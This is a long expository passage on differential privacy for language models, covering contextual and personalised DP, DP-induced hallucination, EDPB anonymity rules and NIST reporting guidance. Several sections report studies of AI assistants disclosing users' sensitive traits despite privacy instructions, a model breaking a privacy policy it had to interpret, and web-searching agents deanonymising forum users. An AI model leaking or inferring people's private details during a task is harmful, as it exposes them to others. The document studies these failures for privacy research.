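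Fewer neighbours can mean less noise, because the noise depends on how much the answer could change between neighbours. Sadia and colleagues illustrate this with a resident, a doctor in training, who asks about diagnoses in a database of three patients. The policy lets the resident see the diagnoses of the first two, and a fourth patient might be added:

| Patient | Change in the answer if removed or added | May the resident see the diagnosis? | Can this patient differ between contextual neighbours? |
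|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 if removed | Yes | No |
| P2 | 6 if removed | Yes | No |
| P3 | 2 if removed | No | Yes |
| P4 (not in the database) | 12 if added | No | Yes |

The policy reduces the largest change that a removal can cause in the answer from 10 to 2. But adding P4 would change the answer by 12, and it remains a permitted difference because it changes nothing that the resident may see. If the guarantee covers additions as well as removals, the policy does not reduce the noise needed in this example. It can reduce the noise if the guarantee covers only removals or changes to existing entries, or if the database's rules restrict what anyone can add.

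The tests used 150 cases from each of three areas of privacy law. Translation is scored by F1, which combines missed and mistaken matches and is 100% for a perfect translation. A leak is an answer that reveals something the policy prohibits:

| Area | F1 for translating the policy | Leaks with PIMENTO | Leaks when a language model reads the policy and decides | Noise compared with ordinary DP, 90% of records authorised |
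|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 68% | 0% | 18% | 0.60 |
| Consumer data | 71% | 2.1% | 52% | 0.44 |
| Children's data | 90% | 1.3% | 44% | 0.89 |

PIMENTO's leak rates are much lower than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna when that model applies the policy itself. PIMENTO leaked nothing when it used hand-written rules instead of the translated ones. But the leak rate does not count permitted information that PIMENTO wrongly withheld, so a system that refused every question would also score zero.

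The noise figures are less informative because the policies in the tests never produced the situations in which contextual DP helps. Sadia and colleagues instead authorised a growing share of the records artificially. The last column therefore shows how much the method could reduce noise when someone is already authorised to see nine-tenths of the data, not how much it would reduce noise in real hospitals.

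PIMENTO also uses some of its privacy budget before it answers. Two correct database queries can give the same count but need different amounts of noise, because they pass through different tables. To find the one that needs less noise, PIMENTO first makes an artificial copy of the database, with an ε of 1.6 in the tests, and experiments on the copy. It found a correct query with the least noise about 75% of the time. The answer itself used ε = 1, so the total was 2.6, which can raise a 10% suspicion to as much as 60%.

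The proof that PIMENTO respects the policy assumes that the language model has translated the policy faithfully, and an F1 of 68% shows that the translation can be far from faithful. The database must also record the notes correctly. Sadia and colleagues point to recent software that scores above 95% at building such databases, but the DP guarantee protects a row of a table, not the sentences it came from. If the software records Bob's illness under Alice's name, the noise protects Alice instead of Bob.

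Missed facts do less harm, however, when a system answers questions from a database than when a model trains on the text. If a detector overlooks a remark about Alice's divorce, the remark stays in the training text and the model can learn it without noise. If PIMENTO's software overlooks the same remark, the divorce never enters the database, so no answer can depend on it, although the count will be slightly wrong.

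With DP, PIMENTO can only count things, such as patients with a certain diagnosis, and cannot train a model to write emails. Extending contextual DP to training would be difficult because which datasets count as neighbours depends on who is asking, while training produces one set of parameters for everyone. If the model is for the public, the curator can hold fixed only what the public may already see and must protect nearly every secret with ordinary DP.

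### Could each person draw their own boundary?

A privacy policy or a company's list gives everyone the same boundaries, although people disagree about what is private. Personalised DP, which Zach Jorgensen, Ting Yu and Graham Cormode proposed in 2015, lets each user *u* choose their own ε_u, but not which of their information counts as private. For neighbouring datasets that differ in that user's data, the usual factor e^ε becomes e^(ε_u).

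A curator can achieve this by leaving some people's data out at random. Suppose a computation provides ε = 1 to everyone whose data it uses. If it uses Alice's data only with probability *q*, her ε falls to ln(1 + *q*·(e − 1)), the same formula as in the repair by Zhao and colleagues. To give Alice an ε of 0.1, the curator would include her data about 6% of the time. Individualised versions of DP-SGD similarly use a cautious person's examples in fewer training steps, or clip that person's gradients to a shorter length so that the same noise hides them better.

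Letting each person choose their own ε changes how strongly their data is protected, but not which data is protected. Suppose Alice chooses ε = 0.1 and Bob chooses 4. Alice's guarantee allows a 10% suspicion to rise only to about 11%. But both have written about her divorce, and her choice doesn't apply to Bob's messages, so the combined ε is 4.1 and a 10% suspicion about the divorce could rise to 87%.

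She also cannot ask for strict protection of the divorce and looser protection of her recipes, because personalised DP can vary protection between records but not within one, as Shi and colleagues note. Ganesh and colleagues point out that people with no stake in the model's success have every reason to choose the strongest protection on offer, so the curator may gain nothing by letting them choose.

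A personal boundary would need something more like selective DP with a different policy function for each person. Alice could ask for protection of everything about her divorce, and Bob for everything about his health. The curator can satisfy both requests by protecting every token that anyone has marked, but the marked share of the text grows with each request. In the GPT-2 experiment, raising that share from 16% to 35% of tokens eliminated about two-thirds of selective DP's advantage over ordinary DP-SGD. If thousands of people drew boundaries, little unmarked text might remain.

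Alice's request would also have to cover messages she has never seen. She could describe the secret to the curator, who could use a language model to search everyone's messages for it, including Bob's question about custody. But this would reveal the secret to the curator, and any message the search missed would be unprotected.

Bob would lose less than if the curator deleted his messages. Charlie could still read them, and the model would just learn less from the marked words. Most people would probably accept that for a divorce. But someone accused of harassment could make the same request about the warnings in a whisper network, and the curator would have to decide whether to grant it.

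## What can a differentially private language model still reveal, and what does it lose?

The protection DP training guarantees for a piece of information depends on how many units contain it, not on how private it is. Suppose a single web page gives the year a village's bridge opened. A model not trained on the page might guess the year correctly once in 200 tries. Training on the page with ε = 2 per sequence can raise that probability by a factor of at most 7.4, to 3.7%, ignoring δ. If two sequences give the year, the limit is 27%, and if three do, the guarantee sets no limit. The limits would be the same for the year a villager entered treatment for alcoholism.

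DP training therefore keeps a model from learning rare public facts, and it protects a secret poorly once many units contain it, as with the 300 journalists. A guarantee for listed secrets avoids the second problem, but only for those secrets. No training guarantee, whatever its unit, covers information that reaches a model by another route.

### Rare facts and false ones

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that when models trained with DP have not learned a fact, they tend to give a wrong answer rather than a vague one or none. They call a claim a hallucination if the model's training data do not support it.

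They started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, whose training data stop in 2020. They fine-tuned it on 231 Wikipedia articles about science and 124 about AI that people had created since then, mixed with 20,000 other articles. The protected unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. They then gave each model the title of an article and had it write the text. Software split the result into single claims, and another language model checked each claim against the real article. The table gives the percentage of claims that the article supported:

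| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The drops are small, but the gain from fine-tuning was small too. On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 points. Fine-tuning with DP added 0.9 at ε = 16 and subtracted 1.3 at ε = 8, though that loss may be due to chance. The models with DP had learned little from the new articles but still wrote about the articles' subjects at length.

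Five graduate students also checked claims about 30 of the AI topics. Where both models had scored at least 50%, the students found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the ε = 16 model's. They often disagreed with the software about whether the article supported a claim, so the scores in the table are rough.

The loss was larger when DP covered all of training. VaultGemma scored 39.5% on the science articles, against 50.4% for Gemma 3, the model of the same size without DP. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored about the same as VaultGemma (39.1%), although VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2 could not have. VaultGemma scored much higher than GPT-2 on the AI articles (43.2% against 27.7%), but GPT-2 predates most of the products those articles describe.

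### How noise turns into false statements

To see how noise could produce false claims, Ramesh and colleagues built a simple model that counts which word follows which in short invented statements about a person, a food and a place. They added random noise to every count, including counts of zero, and set negative results to zero. The model made more false statements as they added more noise.

Suppose the statement that Ada eats figs appears once in the data, and there are 25 possible foods. Without noise, figs have a count of 1 and every other food has 0, so the model always picks figs. At ε = 1 for each statement, the noise has an average size of 3. About half of the other 24 foods then get a positive count, which also averages 3, and their total is far larger than the count for figs. The model picks figs only about 5% of the time. If the statement had appeared 100 times, the model would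 pick figs roughly three-quarters of the time.

The fine-tuned versions of GPT-J showed a similar effect. The stricter the ε, the more tokens it took to make up 90% of the model's probability for the next word. On subjects GPT-J already knew, the most likely tokens kept their order and false claims hardly increased, but on new subjects the order changed and false claims increased.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries, and varied how often each one appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass to learn a fact, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60 appearances per pass.

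The definition of DP allowed this learning, since sixty copies at ε = 13 have a combined ε of 780, which is enough for the model to learn the fact perfectly. The noise prevented it, and the amount of noise depends on the size of the training set as well as on ε. The invented facts appeared only 580 times in each pass, but noise does the least damage in very large batches. VaultGemma has a much stricter ε and still learned some facts, answering about 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. The thresholds in this experiment are therefore a poor guide to how often a fact must appear in a web-sized collection for a model to learn it.

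Theoretical work suggests that privacy interferes much less with learning to write acceptable text. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees *n* strings from an unknown language and must produce a new valid one. A string that makes up a share *p* of the language appears about *np* times in the sample. By group privacy, a learner with δ = 0 must, with probability of about e^(−ε*np*), act as if the string had never appeared. The chance of failure can still shrink exponentially as *n* grows, provided certain information about the possible languages is public. For small ε, the learner needs at most about 1/ε times as many strings as it would without privacy, up to a constant, and a tiny positive δ removes even this increase. But the theory counts any valid string as a success, so these results don't cover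 questions with only one right answer, such as a question about the bridge.

A perfect unit would solve part of the problem. If the curator could protect only secrets, the definition would no longer prevent the model from learning about the bridge. DP-SGD might still do so, because it adds noise to everything the model learns in a step, although the weighting that Ganesh and colleagues devised for a company's list of secrets reduces the noise needed. A model that had rightly learned nothing about Alice's marriage could also invent an answer when asked about it. Training a model to say that it doesn't know may help, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test this.

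### Private fine-tuning on public text

Ramesh and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning with DP had damaged the knowledge GPT-J gained in its original training. They tested it on 250 Wikipedia articles from that training data and found no significant difference between the versions with and without DP. This is good for accuracy, but also means that private fine-tuning does not remove what a model has learned about the people in its earlier training data.

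Many private language models have this gap, including Google's keyboard models and the email models of Chua and colleagues. The benefit of starting with public data is easiest to see in image recognition. On a standard test, models trained with DP and no public data recognise about 39% of pictures at ε = 8. A model first trained without DP on four billion web images reaches 86.8% at the much stricter ε = 1.

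Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in the position paper *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, argue that nobody should call a model privacy-preserving because it was pretrained on public data and then fine-tuned with differential privacy. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², and promises that the model is private. A user called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:", and the model completes it with his real number and address. The company replies that it has kept its promise, since Peter had posted the number years before in a report to the government. The company is invented, but Peter W. is real, and GPT-2 does reproduce his number.

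Peter published the number himself, but GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about politics, whose writers probably did not know they were being recorded. In another reported case, a programmer accidentally uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the coding assistant Copilot memorised it, and another user emptied the wallet.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do harm even with information someone else put on the web, because it can spread that information much further. They compare this to doxxing, in which someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them where anyone can find them. The comparison fits contextual integrity well, since Peter gave his number to readers of a technical report and a chat service passes it to people with no interest in the report. Tramèr and colleagues also worry that people who see such leaks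 from a "private" model will stop trusting DP where it does cover all the data, as in a census.

This gap exists because the guarantee leaves out data, so closing it doesn't require a better unit. *VaultGemma* gives the same reason for applying DP from the start, warning that private fine-tuning alone can create a "false sense of security". But VaultGemma's guarantee would still do little for Peter if a dozen online directories had copied his number. A unit that covered every copy of the number would solve this, but someone would have to decide that a number Peter posted himself counts as a secret.

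Tramèr and colleagues suggest training on low-risk text, such as Wikipedia, or on text whose writers have agreed to this use. They leave open whether such a collection would be good enough.

### Guessing traits from a comment

Even a model that had memorised nobody's details could reveal things about people it never trained on, by inferring them from what those people write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, income, place of birth and relationship status. The researchers had first worked out the answers by hand, which took about 112 hours. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. It cost a hundredth as much as a human investigator.

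In one example, a commuter complains about an intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne because drivers make hook turns there. Software that removes names and places would not help, since the comment contains neither. The models could often still infer a person's location and age from text that such software had cleaned.

DP training does not limit this inference. The commuter's comment reached the model after training, and the fact about Melbourne appears in so many units that DP allows the model to learn it, just as DP allows a study to show that smoking causes cancer even if the finding raises Mary's insurance premiums. Even the most careful definition of a unit would not prevent such inferences. If someone pasted Bob's question about custody into a chatbot, the model could infer the divorce even if its training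 data contained nothing from Alice, Bob or Charlie.

### Naming an anonymous writer

Newer systems can also work out who the writer is. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

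The agent would probably find a smaller share of users who are trying to hide than of users who link to their LinkedIn profile. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on transcripts of scientists talking to an AI interviewer about their work, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They judged that the agent had correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists in this test. The agent found its clues in the transcripts and on the open web, so its model's training data hardly mattered.

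The training data matter more in the newest experiment. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had been public, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. On newly published texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence.

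The model's success depended on how much of a person's writing it had probably seen. On Reddit it identified 2% of comments from accounts with no other activity in the same forum during the previous year, 13% from accounts with up to 50 posts, and 69% from accounts with more than 500. The model has learned what a person writes about and how, which is not memorisation in the usual sense because it reproduces no passage.

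The choice of unit does matter here. Five hundred posts fill many sequences, so only user-level DP would stop a model from learning a prolific writer's habits. If a model succeeds roughly 2% of the time with writers it has never read, then user-level DP at ε = 2 would limit it to at most about 15% with the writers it now recognises 69% of the time. Nobody has yet trained a leading model this way, and most web pages don't state which user wrote them.

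A perfect version of that unit would still leave many writers exposed. Desai and colleagues took 34 new research papers and asked Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, to name two people who work on each paper's problem. Given five keywords, it named one of the authors for 12% of the papers, and given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. When it had the full text and was asked directly who wrote the paper, the figure was 76%. Much of the evidence is therefore knowledge of who works on what, which colleagues' papers and conference programmes also contain. An attacker can add more at run time. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the public list of the conference's reviewers, its success on a sample of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

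Writers can do little about this. Deleting old posts does not change a model already trained on them. Paraphrasing texts with an AI model to disguise their style only lowered Opus 5.5's success on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%. The companies could train their models to refuse requests to identify a writer, but even Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which refused most often, refused for fewer than 2% of the texts.

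### Prompts, memories and connected tools

People also give private information to models directly. Tramèr and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning works best with models too large for a phone or a laptop, so users have to send their text to a company's servers. A guarantee for the training data does not protect that text. The position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of privacy incident, and DP training addresses only the leakage of training data. The others include breaches of stored chats and AI agents that leak the contents of a database they can search. According to the paper, 92% of research deals with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats.

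An assistant that remembers its user can leak private information without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the invented memories of ten people, such as purchases and searches. They added three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial trouble. Each model then answered a routine message on the person's behalf, for example from someone booking hotel rooms for a conference. A second language model, playing the recipient, saw only the message and the reply, and had three guesses at the person's sensitive traits.

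The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the share of cases in which the recipient guessed the trait although the assistant had no such records. These are the results when the assistant had instructions to protect privacy:

| Model behind the assistant | Reply names the trait | Recipient can infer the trait |
|---|---|---|
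| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

A case counts as a leak if any of five sampled replies reveals the trait, so the rate for a single reply is lower. Replies often revealed the trait through considerate requests. For example, an assistant might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, and a colleague arranging the trip can work out that the traveller has diabetes.

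A company could also apply DP here by limiting how much any one memory can change a reply. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests for nearly that property. It gives a model 15 randomly chosen memories from one user's profile and checks whether the model's output on a task reveals that a particular memory was among them. The unit is easier to define than in a folder of emails because the software stores memories as separate entries. But one condition can appear in several entries, as in the three records that Huang and colleagues used, and the combined ε then grows as it does in training.

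Suppose the company solved this too, and treated every trace of the user's diabetes as one unit. At a small ε, the assistant would be about equally likely to ask for a refrigerator whether or not the user had diabetes, so the colleague would learn almost nothing. But the user might arrive with insulin and nowhere to keep it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could instead ask whether the room has a refrigerator without giving the reason. That question still depends on the diabetes, so a strict DP guarantee would discourage it, although few users would mind.

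## What can people whose words are used be promised?

A company that trains a model on its customers' messages could truthfully tell them that the model is differentially private whether ε was 1 or 1,000, and whether the unit was a word or a person. Stronger promises are often false. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. DP cannot guarantee that, because it only limits how much one unit of data changes the odds of any result. To be both true and informative, a promise has to state the limit and the unit.

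### What a complete claim includes

NIST published the final version of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines arrange the things to check in a pyramid and warn of common mistakes, which they call privacy hazards. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance, ε is at the top and depends on everything below it, including the unit of privacy, the algorithm, the security of the original data and how the data were collected. An ε of 1 does not protect employees if a thief copies their emails. The summary adds that protecting all of a user's data is the safest default, and that an ε above ten may give no meaningful protection. NIST's glossary defines the unit of privacy as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets".

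*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), an earlier guide by Natalia Ponomareva and others, has a checklist for people who train models. Its authors had noticed that published work often gives only ε, and sometimes δ. For a model trained on a company's emails, their checklist would require this:

| What to report | What it means for the emails |
|---|---|
| Whom people have to trust | Whether the company holds the original emails and adds the noise itself |
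| Which uses of the data the guarantee covers | The last training run alone, or also the trial runs and any statistics that engineers used to prepare the emails |
| What counts as the output | The finished model alone, or every version saved along the way |
| Privacy unit | One email, everything an account sent, or everything it sent and received |
| Rule for neighbouring datasets | Whether they differ by removing, replacing or blanking one unit |
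| How the engineers calculated ε | The method, its assumptions, and whether the training met them |
| The guarantee itself | ε and δ |
| Code | Published where possible, so that others can check it |

Engineers can easily forget to count earlier uses of the data. Suppose they train ten versions of a model on the same emails, each at ε = 1, and release the one that does best on public text. The total ε could be as high as 10. More careful accounting would give a lower total, but they still couldn't report ε = 1.

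The assumptions matter because many calculations of ε for DP-SGD suppose that each training step picks its examples independently at random, while engineers often shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. The guide calls the resulting claims "technically incorrect" and traces the mistake to the 2016 experiments of Abadi and colleagues. Where training does not match the assumption, it recommends also reporting an ε that doesn't depend on random sampling.

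A claim should also make clear how its unit relates to a person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that people who worry about privacy are often the ones who change their identifiers most, for instance by opening a new private browser session for each embarrassing website. If the unit is a browser cookie, these users therefore get the weakest protection.

Units can also be short periods of time. Apple's documentation uses a single data-collection event as the unit, according to Damien Desfontaines's blog, Ted is writing things. Desfontaines converted Apple's figures to a unit of one user's data on one day and got ε = 2 for statistics on which kinds of health data people record, and ε = 16 for statistics on websites that play videos automatically. By simple addition, a phone that contributed health statistics every day for a month would have a combined ε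 of 60.

Public registries could make such differences easier to spot. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) presents an interactive prototype that builds on a 2019 proposal by Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan. The open-source project OpenDP now runs a registry based largely on that design, according to its *References and resources* page. In a 2026 talk, NIST scientist Howarth said an official registry would launch around August 2026.

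### An exact version of a vague claim

Imagine that a company with 20,000 employees has fine-tuned a model on their emails and announces that "this model is differentially private". An exact version might be:

> We fine-tuned a public language model on our employees' emails. Our IT department holds the original emails and added the noise. The guarantee is ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each account, and it covers the text of every email the account sent or received. Two collections are neighbours if they differ only in the text of one account's emails. The figures include our nine trial runs, the final run and every version of the model we saved. We chose the rules for preparing the emails without looking at their text. The guarantee does not hide who emailed whom. It does not cover the public text the model learned from first, or anything you type into the finished model. Our calculation assumes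 that each training step picks emails at random, which ours did. The code is public.

This is the guarantee for everyone on an email, described earlier as multi-attribution DP. Few employees would read the full statement or know what ε = 2 means for them, so Alice could get a shorter version. If a colleague who has the model thinks there is a 10% chance that she is getting divorced, and the only evidence is in emails she sent or received, the model can raise that to at most 45%. If other people have emailed each other about her divorce without including her, the company cannot give her a figure.

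The company can promise even less to someone without an account, such as the wife whose spouse emailed her social security number. It could tell her only that it limits what the model learns from each employee's emails.

Some developers already limit their claims in this way. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk about Google's tools, Sinha (2026) describes the aim as protecting particular fine-tuning datasets against attempts to extract them. A customer can tell from this that the promise concerns the data they supply, not the privacy of everyone whose writing shaped the model.

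### What people take DP to promise

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *"I need a better description"*, surveyed 2,424 people about DP. Respondents cared about the kinds of leak that DP limits and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions that companies and agencies used raised expectations haphazardly, and some of them were wrong for some systems. For example, someone who reads that DP adds noise to their data may think the company never sees the original. This is true when phones add the noise, but not when a company collects everyone's emails and adds noise during training.

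Explaining ε helps. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of explaining it on 963 people. Two gave the odds that somebody could draw a certain conclusion with and without a person's data, and one showed examples of the noisy results. The odds worked better than the examples or a typical description that left ε out. People were also less willing to share their data when ε was larger and the protection weaker, so they were not just responding to reassuring words.

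Even a clear explanation of ε = 2 could mislead Alice, though, if she took it to cover her divorce wherever anyone mentioned it.

### Removing private text first

Many companies use data sanitisation, which removes names, numbers and similar details from text before training. Brown and colleagues, who list Microsoft, PayPal and Mastercard among its users, accept that it works for details that have a fixed format and are private in any context, but secrets in prose are as hard to mark out for deletion as they are for DP. Removing details is also not enough when the whole conversation is private. Bob expected nobody outside the crisis service to read his texts, with or without his name in them. Software strict enough to remove everything private might delete nearly all of the text.

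Ponomareva and colleagues likewise call sanitisation "increasingly inadequate", but they cite Brown and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent finding. They also discuss a newer alternative, replacing real emails with artificial ones that imitate them. They warn that it is a "common and dangerous misconception" to think such synthetic data is automatically private, because the model that writes it can copy the originals. Training that model with DP limits the copying, but the curator still has to choose a unit.

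### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues conclude that companies should train language models only on text that its writers explicitly meant for the public, which they distinguish from text that anyone can access. The Enron emails are on the web because of an investigation, and people sometimes make social media posts public by mistake. Writers also delete or correct pages, but a model trained on the old version keeps it.

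It is hard to tell from a web page whether its writer meant everything on it to be public, as with Peter W.'s phone number. Even when the writer did, the people mentioned may not have wanted that, as when someone posts a neighbour's address to harass them. A curator would therefore need to know what both the writer and the people in the text wanted. A company could instead train only on low-risk text such as Wikipedia, as Tramèr and colleagues suggest, but the model would then see little everyday conversation, which a chat assistant or phone keyboard most needs to imitate.

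### A personal model on one's own device

Training only on text intended for the public leaves out private conversation, but the user could supply it. Brown and colleagues suggest, as a promising middle ground, training a model on text intended for the public, fine-tuning it on one person's messages on that person's own device, and letting nobody else use it. No one then has to choose an ε, because the model can reveal to its user only text that the user could already read.

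This works as long as the output stays with the user, but people mostly use writing assistants to write to others. Bob's phone holds Alice's message about her divorce. If he starts an email to their old classmates with "Alice can't come because", his personal model may suggest her divorce as the reason. Alice has some protection because Bob would see the suggestion before sending it, but an assistant that answers emails by itself would remove that check. The most capable models are also too large for a phone.

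### Teaching models discretion

Bob knows about the divorce and can keep it to himself. Brown and colleagues explain this ability with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, in which speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and only what is relevant. In 2022 they thought language models were far from being able to do this.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in situations where people would not, and ChatGPT 57% of the time. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave models tasks to carry out for a user, such as writing a message. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable.

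Newer models are more careful about what they state outright, but in the 2026 tests described earlier, their replies still let recipients infer sensitive traits. GPT-5.6 Luna also often broke a privacy policy that it had to interpret for itself. These tests differ too much to show a trend, but even the best result would be a poor basis for a promise to Alice.

Further training may lower these rates, and discretion, unlike DP, takes the recipient into account. But a low leak rate only describes how a model behaved in a test, and Brown and colleagues note that attacks only get better. If a company publishes a model's parameters, other people can train the discretion away, and any secret the model memorised would still be there. The model may also lack the facts it needs, such as whether Alice has told her manager about the divorce.

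### Why one person's consent is not enough

A company might avoid these problems by asking people's permission. Brown and colleagues doubt that users could give informed consent, since even specialists only partly understand what a model may memorise. A precise DP statement would help. With ε = 2 for each account, Alice would at least know how much the text of her own emails could affect the model.

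The statement doesn't help with the second difficulty, which is that everyone who knows a secret would have to agree to its use, as Brown and colleagues argue. Alice's permission cannot cover what she wrote about Bob's surgery. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, made the related point in its comments on the draft guidelines that personal information about someone often comes from somebody else.

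Joint consent is hard to carry out. The company would have to find everyone who knows the secret, and asking them would reveal it to anyone wrongly included. Joint consent would also give each person a veto. If each of the 300 journalists on the Panama Papers independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 5%. Requiring only the subject's consent would be simpler, but it would let a person accused in a whisper network decide what the people warning each other could contribute. Under either rule, the company would be deciding whose wishes count, and Alice ticking a box would not settle which rule it should use.

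### When a model counts as anonymous

Consent matters less in the EU if the model is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out a test for AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A law firm's summary, Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, gives the two conditions. Both of these must be "insignificant", considering every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

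- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data the company used to develop the model
- the likelihood that a user could obtain such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not

The European Data Protection Board does not accept that AI models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and authorities decide case by case, according to *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The company has to supply evidence that its model is anonymous. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* lists differential privacy among the design measures that authorities should consider, along with tests against the latest extraction attacks and detailed records of how the company chose its data.

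The EDPB returned to anonymity in July 2026, when it adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). They replace 2014 advice on data in general. The consultation ran until 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports, so the wording may still change. Under the draft, a dataset is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link it to other data about that person, or infer anything "specific and meaningful" about someone. A dataset that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but the company has to analyse it further.

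For inference, the EDPB suggests a comparison that closely resembles DP. It applies a process A, which is supposed to make data anonymous, to a dataset D and to D′, a copy of D without any data relating to a man called John Smith. An inference about him that can be made from both A(D) and A(D′) comes from knowledge about people in general, while one that can be made only from A(D) depends on his data. The guidelines also treat general findings as DP does. A bank's records can still be anonymous even if they show that customers of a certain kind often fail to repay loans and the bank uses that pattern to judge a new applicant. Mary's insurance premiums also rose because of a general finding.

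A DP guarantee limits the difference between A(D) and A(D′), but only if removing John Smith's data changes a single unit. The EDPB counts all the data relating to him as his data, which, as *Nowak* established, includes what other people wrote about him. None of the language models described so far has a guarantee that treats all of this data as one unit, not even those that protect each user.

The legal test also concerns how likely someone is to identify a person or learn something about them, while ε limits how much that likelihood changes. Suppose a stranger's eight-digit phone number occurs in one of VaultGemma's training sequences. A random guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, and at ε = 2 the model can raise that to at most about 1 in 13.5 million, which is clearly insignificant. If seven sequences contain the number, the limit under the group privacy rule is about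 1 in 83, leaving δ aside. If the secret is an illness that somebody already thinks is 10% likely, the limit is 45% even when only one sequence contains it. That is a worst case, but a company relying on the proof alone could hardly call it insignificant. The guidelines require the likelihood to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset, so good protection for people who occur only once would not make up for poor protection of the others.

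In other respects DP is stricter than the law. Its guarantee holds even if an attacker knows all the other data and has unlimited computing power, whereas the law considers only means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. The guarantee also holds as attacks improve, while the EDPB expects re-identification to become easier over time and advises companies to reassess their data periodically. A model with a weak guarantee, or none, might therefore pass the legal test, at least for a while, if thorough attacks found nothing.

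Under the guidelines, which follow *EDPS v SRB*, the answer can also depend on who has the model. A company that lets only its own staff query a model has to consider fewer attackers than one that publishes the parameters. For published parameters, the EDPB's list of possible attackers includes investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals.

If a small ε covered everything about each person, whoever wrote it, a DP guarantee would mostly meet the test. With the units that companies use now, the guarantee is useful evidence, but companies also need to test the finished model with attacks, especially ones that look for information about people whom many others have written about. The EDPB also tells companies not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable. A company that called its email model anonymous because it had trained with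 DP could therefore break that rule, even if its ε was correct.
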